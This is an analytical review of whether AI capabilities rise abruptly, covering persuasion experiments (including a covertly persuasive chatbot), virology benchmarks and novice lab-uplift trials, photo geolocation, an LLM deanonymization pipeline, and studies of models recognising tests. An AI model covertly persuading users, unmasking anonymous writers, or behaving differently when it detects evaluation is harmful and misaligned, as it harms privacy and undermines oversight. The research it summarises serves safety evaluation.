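In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than its 14.7-pence lead. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and if the lead stayed the same, the ratio would be almost 11 at the lower end and 2.3 at the upper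 end.

None of this requires a jump in AI's ability. The AI moved political opinions by about 13 points, only slightly more than the updated GPT-4o's 11.8 a year earlier and less than the 15.9 estimated for the best combination. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had already scored 8.6, about the same as the elite debaters. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the issues differed and the later conversations were longer. Still, they suggest that AI may have caught up with champion debaters by early 2025, more than a year before anyone reported the comparison. The 2026 result looks like a continuing trend measured against a new group of people. Researchers could test this by putting older models through the same contest.

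Persuasion has risen much more evenly than software exploitation, perhaps because an argument, unlike an exploit, can still work if one of its parts fails. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, slowing the AI down, which removed 25 claims, should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. It reduced it by only 4.2, so extra claims probably bring diminishing returns. People's reluctance to change their minds may also limit progress. Either effect would produce small steps even without competition, which weakens persuasion as evidence against Christiano's claim.

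### One point or twenty-one

A model's persuasion score depends on what people are asked to do afterwards. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real causes. A conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt.

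With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so this doesn't prove the two are unrelated. The results for one prompt are clearer. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of eight strategies it produced the fewest extra signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on one measure without changing its score on the other.

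When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted people from their three opinion experiments after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

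Even the size of this contrast depends on the measure. On a finer attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a ratio of about 11 to 1 instead of 21 to 1.

Openness probably wasn't what made the single conversation work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), warning people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference to its success. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, another 2026 experiment, showed people the AI's exact instructions as well as its aim, and persuasion fell on all 60 issues tested. If openness has any effect, it seems to make people more wary.

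Exposure is a better explanation. The open conversation made people discuss the policy, but the covert chatbot could discuss it only after they raised it, and most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. The open conversation also came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, since a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Experiments that pay people to talk about politics guarantee that they receive the message, and so measure whether they accept it.

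The 21 points are the better measure of what the model can do, and the 1 point of what this particular use of it would achieve. The 1-point figure could rise abruptly without any change in the model, for example if someone found a way to start political conversations with millions of people. There is little sign of this so far. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in experiments has not yet led to visible influence outside them.

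### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically test models for persuasion, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level.

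The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion is measurable, but its harms usually build up slowly, and deaths on that scale are difficult to trace to a chatbot's arguments. These criteria probably explain much of OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

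In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, the framework's label for risks that need further study before the company can track them. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the first version, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. His objection seems right as far as forecasting goes, because rules against misuse can reduce harm but don't show how quickly the underlying ability is growing.

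Refusals can hide that growth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as weaken it, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such refusals show that a safeguard worked, but not how persuasive the model would be without it. OpenAI's safeguards don't block all political argument, since GPT-5.4 was one of the models Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used against human persuaders.

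Measurement continued outside the company. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. AISI's researchers also took part in the large experiments of 2025 and 2026. But outside researchers mostly test commercial models that are already released, so if a developer's next model became much more persuasive during training, outsiders would probably find out only after its release.

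## Virology: a capability first tested after it had passed the experts

Researchers began measuring AI's persuasiveness well before it could beat professional persuaders. There was no comparable public record of AI's skill in practical virology until April 2025, when SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). By then the best model outscored nearly all the virologists who took the test. Virology is a dual-use field because the skills used to make vaccines can also be used to cause an outbreak.

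### What the test measures

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They test tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up more from colleagues and failed experiments than from textbooks. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

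Virologists named the areas they knew best and answered questions in those areas. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except colleagues and AI models. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own areas.

The scoring is strict, which helps explain why specialists averaged only 22%. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Suppose there are six statements and each judgement is independent. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 87% correctly will get about 43%. So although the model's score was double the experts', it may have been only about nine percentage points more accurate on each statement.

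The correct answers are also the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists, scattered across papers, patents and online forums. The virologists o3 beat were working alone and couldn't ask colleagues, so a laboratory team might have done better.

### Scores of the older models

SecureBio also tested models that were already on the market. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds the share of experts that several of them beat, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, gives further scores:

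| Model | Release | Score | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
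| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

The last two scores come from SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. OpenAI's o1 scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro but beat more experts, so differences of a few points mean little.

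Models passed the experts some time between February and October 2024, and the public found out 6 to 14 months later. The date depends on the measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert, which would put the date at February, although Google later updated that model under the same name. GPT-4o was still below the experts' average score of 22.1% in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above it by October. A straight line between those two models' scores crosses the average in June.

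There is no sign that o3 jumped ahead. The best score in the table rose by 16 points between May and December 2024. At that rate, it would have risen another 10 points by mid-April 2025, and o3 added just under 9. The largest step, almost 15 points, was from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That step probably overstates how far the frontier moved, because Gemini 1.5 Pro beat more experts than GPT-4o did and so was probably already ahead of it.

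Retrospective testing should find intermediate scores like these if a surprise comes from testing late. Most of the surprise of April 2025 therefore came from the lack of an earlier test. The evidence is weaker for the period before February 2024, because the table starts with a model that had already passed the median expert and so would not show a leap in 2023. SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard covering more than three years of models, which should help settle whether there was one.

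AISI had been measuring something similar with its own set of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques across biology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first outscored people with biology doctorates on this set in 2024. So at least one government body could see models' biological knowledge approach and then pass the expert level, even though no public test of practical virology existed.

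Progress on the VCT has slowed since the test appeared. The best score in the table rose by about 10 points in the 14 months after o3, roughly as much as it had gained in the six months before. The 100% maximum can't explain the slowdown, because the best score is still near 50%. Errors in the answer key might lower the real ceiling, since SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers.

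SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model about nine points above GPT-5.5 on a test of very specialised biological knowledge, but only about two points above it on the VCT. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over easy and hard questions could therefore rise slowly while the most worrying part of the capability rises faster.

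Comparisons also require the same version of the test. Beam's score, for example, can't simply be added to the table, because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions from a version with 279 questions, on which experts scored 21.1%.

### What earlier tests had missed

Biology benchmarks existed before 2025, but they did not test practical virology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests knowledge of the concepts behind biological and other weapons. AI Frontiers reports that o1 scored about 87% on it, against 60% for experts. A sceptic could reasonably reply that knowing the theory doesn't make anyone good at experiments.

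ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench came closer, because they test whether models can find problems in common laboratory procedures. But neither focuses on virology, and their results suggested that models were only approaching expert level in spring 2025. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%. On BioLP-bench, the smaller o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. But in the same month, o3 scored twice as high as experts on the VCT. A forecaster who relied on the closest available tests would have expected rapid progress but underestimated how far models had already come.

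The VCT soon became part of routine safety testing, and according to TakeOverBench, major developers share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Epoch AI found that benchmarks like this made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### New safeguards in 2025

While models scored below experts, a developer could cite the results as evidence that its model added little risk. A developer can't do that once its model outscores the experts, although the higher score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

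One of them was Anthropic, which placed Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025. It based this decision partly on trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons and did notably better with the model's help. xAI added safeguards in response to the VCT results, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's change came 15 months after the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that delay was probably avoidable, because an earlier test would have given developers a reason to start sooner, but safeguards also take time to build. METR (2026) estimates that the filters that detect dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should have them ready before a study shows an urgent need.

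The safeguards remain incomplete. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests.

As with persuasion, refusals can hide a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, which covers especially dangerous human pathogens. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a more capable model can score lower than its predecessor. SecureBio partly avoided this problem with GPT-5.5 because OpenAI switched off the model's biological content filters for the tests.

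### From good answers to laboratory work

AI Frontiers argues that public access to virology skills through AI raises the risk of an attack by orders of magnitude, since it extends those skills from a few hundred leading virologists to hundreds of millions of users. But access to good answers doesn't give a novice those skills. Experts wrote the VCT's questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer or have the manual skill to carry out a correct one. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that manuals and patient help from AI models can teach a novice enough to use an expert's advice.

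Novices do gain a great deal from AI on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across eight benchmarks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which corresponds to accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%.

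The study was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, including the VCT, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds did the coding tasks. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not make full use of them. On one long virology task, access to AI made no clear difference. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper, so the models' usual advantage may lie partly in finding the right information.

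About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, so this result is weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter precautions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the objection much more rigorously in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory without instruction. Three core tasks represented steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most, or had been much shorter.

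Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people succeeded that AI could plausibly have caused anything from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

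Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but the steps aren't independent evidence, because people who fail at one usually can't attempt the next.

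Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image. The models also often made errors on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. So the weak result reflects limits in both the models and the people using them, and the trial can't show which mattered more.

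AISI is more confident. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies. The two findings are compatible, because success with AI doesn't by itself show that AI was necessary. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

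### Whether practical help could rise abruptly

Laboratory work, like a software exploit, can fail at any step, so overall success could rise abruptly as people improve at each one. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell task and 5.2% completed all three. If the tasks were independent and the other two equally hard, the success rate on each of those two would have been about 27%. Doubling that rate on both would raise overall success to about 21%, a fourfold increase. The increase would be closer to twofold if the same people tended to succeed at everything. Both estimates leave out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do.

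Practical help from AI could jump even without better models, and with little change in VCT scores, if people learn to ask better questions or other companies build easier tools on top of existing models. VCT scores could also rise without adding much practical help, because an extra ten points may not help someone whose main problem is technique.

Infrequent trials could also make gradual progress look like a jump. Developers launched four leading models during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the best VCT score had risen by another ten points by the following June. METR proposes a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the VCT, but METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

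In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. If a trial did find such a benefit, researchers could give one group the newest models and another the models from 2025 to find out whether the models had improved or people had become better at using them. METR notes that adding a model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, but developers would have to keep the old models available.

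## Locating photographs, identifying writers and recognising tests: capabilities found by chance

SecureBio learned how good models were at virology by building a test. Users and testers discovered other abilities when they tried something on a model and were astonished by the answer. Probably the best-known examples are locating photographs, identifying people from their writing and recognising tests. Each discovery could reflect a sudden jump in ability, an ability that models already had but nobody had elicited, or a steady improvement that nobody had tracked.

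### Locating photographs

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users were posting examples of ChatGPT working out where photographs were taken. The programmer Simon Willison's *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025) compared the experience to science fiction coming to life. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture and, with no further questions, it named the exact location, Marina State Beach in California.

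Two simpler explanations for o3's accuracy had to be ruled out. Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations because it gave the model clues. Photo files can also carry hidden GPS coordinates, so Sam Patterson, a strong player of the Street View guessing game GeoGuessr, planted false coordinates in some files. Willison reports that o3 detected them because they pointed to Bangkok and the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes. Patterson also played o3 over five rounds. The model won narrowly on points, although Patterson's guess was better in three of the five. The result makes o3 a good player, but five rounds are far too few to rank the two.

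Researchers had been publishing on this for at least ten months. *GeoReasoner* (2024), a June 2024 paper about a specialised system for locating street views, used OpenAI's older GPT-4V as one of its comparisons. That August, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that general-purpose models could locate photographs without expert knowledge, and warned about privacy. The models did much better when the prompt told them to reason step by step. With such a prompt, GPT-4o averaged about 4,544 points on a well-known set of photographs. If the researchers used GeoGuessr's usual formula, a guess *d* kilometres from the right place earns

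5,000 × e^(−d/1,493)

and a single guess would have to be within about 143 kilometres to earn that much.

In February 2025, two months before o3, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 named the right country for 84.5% of images and the right city for 14.2%. Its average error was 681 kilometres, though a few very large errors account for much of that. A single guess that far off would earn only about 3,170 points. o1 was probably no worse than GPT-4o, so the two sets of photographs probably differed in difficulty, and their scores can't go on one graph.

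Later results were good but not superhuman. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images in October of that year, with web search available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average accuracy, 56.3%, and the best open model scored 34.7%.

A steady rise that nobody had plotted explains most of this, and late elicitation explains some of it. Step-by-step reasoning had already improved older models, and o3 reasoned that way unprompted. It could also crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning. The measured gap between country and city accuracy matters too, because a model that can already identify the country needs only a moderate improvement to start naming towns and beaches, which is when people notice. A real leap with o3 is still possible. Running GPT-4V, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the same fresh photographs, with and without the tools, would test this. But GPT-4.5, which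 came out seven weeks before o3, also caused surprise. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, an index of writing on what models can infer, lists a post about GPT-4.5's "shockingly impressive" ability to locate photographs.

### Matching anonymous accounts

Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a person's location, occupation and income from their online posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated the further step of going from such facts to a name.

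The researchers measured precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of findable people it identifies correctly. A system can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall. In one experiment, the researchers took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their real identities. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the profiles to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly (67% recall) and 25 wrongly (90% precision), for $1 to $4 a profile.

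A second experiment shows which parts of the method made it succeed. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarised each person's posts, a search found the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries, and other models picked the most likely match and checked it. For comparison, the researchers adapted an older statistical attack that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

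| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI summaries and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a model choosing and checking | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last step doubled recall at 90% precision and multiplied it tenfold at 99%, so even here the size of the jump depends on the precision required. Lermen and colleagues combined models that anyone could already use, so this is a clear case of late elicitation. They think models mostly make such work cheaper, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues. Lower cost alone can suddenly increase harm, because someone who would never pay an investigator for a day's work might pay $4.

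The figures probably overstate how exposed the average user is. People who link their accounts to their names aren't hiding, and everyone in the second experiment had a match to find. If only a share π of the people sought are in the pool, then

precision = πr ÷ [πr + πw + (1 − π)f]

where *r* is recall, *w* is the rate of wrong matches for people who are in the pool, and *f* is the rate of answers for people who aren't. Suppose *r* is 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. If everyone is in the pool, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred is, it falls to 47%. An attacker must then demand more confidence and accept fewer matches. In another experiment, on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that recall at 90% precision would still be about 9% if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

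### Recognising a writer from one text

A discovery Piper made two months later caused more astonishment than this research. She runs the same sort of tests on each new model, including pasting in an unpublished draft and asking who wrote it. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* recounts that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column. The model also recognised her writing in a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. A friend got the same result on another computer, so the model wasn't reading her account details.

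ChatGPT identified the writer of two of the five texts, the film review and the essay. A week earlier, Opus 4.6, the previous Claude, had attributed the film review to someone else. Most anecdotes lack such a before-and-after comparison, but this one covers only a single text. Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes guessed other people in their circle.

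Readers who tried to repeat the result disagreed about it. One at first got wrong names because their account settings contained a list of favourite writers. Another suspected that Claude guessed Piper because she was known for playing this game. A little-known writer whom Opus 4.7 could usually recognise reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that its successor, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly. But a better-known writer said in the discussion that Claude had recognised them since Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.8 succeeded on one text and failed on another.

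Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 to avoid such guesses, but nobody outside the company can be sure. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark, recommends making models choose from a fixed list, which reduces the effect of reluctance to guess. It described most of the evidence at the time as "anecdotal or demonstration-driven".

Much better evidence came in November from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidate authors. One collection held 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews.

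Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Thousands of reviewers can't all have been known for playing guessing games with Claude, so that can't be the general explanation.

The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Someone who used only those answers would therefore correctly identify about 22% of the writers.

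### Did author recognition jump?

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5. On Reddit comments, the newer model identified 31% of the accounts, up from 17% for the older one, which more than doubled the odds of success. On the ICML reviews, the odds rose by only 30%. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, but that probably explains little of the difference, because moving either model from medium to high added less than a point on familiar accounts. So performance did improve, substantially on Reddit comments and modestly on ICML reviews. The improvement can't yet be called a jump under AI Impacts' method, which needs two earlier measurements.

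The step looks even larger for individual writers. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted or commented more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, compared with 2% for inactive users. It named the most familiar users correctly in all five attempts for 93% of their comments, but almost never did so for unfamiliar users. A particular writer may therefore become identifiable with one release, while the average identification rate across all writers rises more slowly. In training experiments, a model similarly learned different examples of one task suddenly but at different times.

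Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest also increased Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it rated as only a little familiar, but made no real difference on very familiar ones. A tester who used only the lowest setting would have missed much of the ability.

Refusals can mislead in the same way. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the ordinary developer interface.

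Older models could do an easier version of the task. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes 2024 research in which Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, chose the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Naming one person out of everybody is far harder, but a model that can choose among ten candidates has much of what it needs to do so, apart from information about enough people.

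Desai and colleagues also have a longer series of results for a related ability, telling whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas and its wording. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 for 59% and the best recent models for about 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with Epoch AI's general index of ability, so general ability accounts for nearly 90% of the variation. Identifying a particular writer is a different but related task, so accuracy at it probably also rises with general ability.

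The surprise of April 2026 therefore most likely came from a steady rise in the ability to identify writers that nobody had plotted, perhaps with a real jump at Opus 4.7. Desai and colleagues could probably settle the matter by running Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the same ICML reviews. The ability also looks like a spillover from learning to predict text, because identifying the writer helps a model predict the next word. Developers have little reason to train for it directly, since unmasking writers would attract few customers and risk a scandal.

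### Recognising tests

In March 2024, Anthropic was testing how well its new model Claude 3 Opus could retrieve a sentence about pizza toppings planted in a long collection of documents on subjects such as programming and start-ups. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence, then added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. Alex Albert of Anthropic described the remark on social media, and it became famous. The test measured retrieval, so Anthropic learned of the model's suspicion only because the model wrote it down.

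Researchers then measured how well models recognise tests. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published later in 2024, includes 400 prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had leading models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, well above guessing but below the 0.92 that people scored.

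Then came a claim that the ability grows predictably. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Instead of asking the models, they looked inside. At each layer, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that hinted at a test. The result is a linear probe, a direction along which the two kinds of prompt separate. They then measured how well the probe sorted the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and reported that its distance from 0.5 followed a power law:

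distance = c × (number of parameters)^b

This formula can't hold indefinitely, since the distance can never exceed 0.5. The researchers also used each model's best layer. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which could create a slight upward trend by itself. The researchers left out the Qwen models, partly because others suspected that these had seen test questions in training. The Qwen scores didn't rise with size, so excluding them made the law look more general than it was.

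Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen back and tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, along with three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe score | Correct when asked |
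|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

With 400 prompts, each probe score is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be chance. The fall from 0.76 to 0.59 in Gemma 2 is far too large to be chance. These results contradict a universal power law, but size might still matter within the families that Chaudhary and colleagues used, since the two studies share only Qwen models.

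Probe results also differ from the models' answers. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model tied for the best probe score in its family but did no better than guessing when asked. A probe shows that a model contains information about testing, but not that the model uses it. Probe scores also depend on prompt format. When Chaudhary and colleagues changed the format for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, its probe score fell substantially.

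The evidence on test recognition is thinner than for photographs or writers, because every model in both probe studies came out after Claude 3 Opus, so the studies can't show what earlier models could do. But a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, surely much weaker than Claude 3 Opus overall, classified 77% of prompts correctly. If such a small model can do this, older large ones probably could to some extent. What was new in March 2024 may have been that a model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The best explanation seems to be that people were late to notice an existing ability, and the measurements can be explained without a sudden jump in ability. One could check by giving the pizza prompt a few hundred times each to Claude 3 Opus and the models before it, and counting how often they commented.

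### Why astonishing stories overstate jumps

People share discoveries that astonish them. Suppose that of 400 abilities, 20 jump and 380 grow gradually. If half of the jumps and one in 20 of the gradual abilities produce a famous story, 10 stories will be about jumps and 19 about gradual growth. Jumps would then make up 5% of the abilities but 34% of the stories. Readers who take every story at face value will overestimate the share of jumps even more, because the other 19 will look like jumps as well.

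The same filter applies to single attempts. If 1,000 people had each given o1 one photograph, it would have named the right city for about 142 of them, given its success rate. Hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a wrong guess, so a few dozen screenshots of the successes would have looked like a superhuman ability. Claude 3 Opus's remark came from one run of a test that Anthropic presumably ran many times.

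Reports of author recognition have an extra bias, because the people best placed to publicise it have published a great deal and are also the easiest to recognise. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by authors without a profile there. A columnist and an occasional commenter could therefore test the same model and honestly report opposite results.

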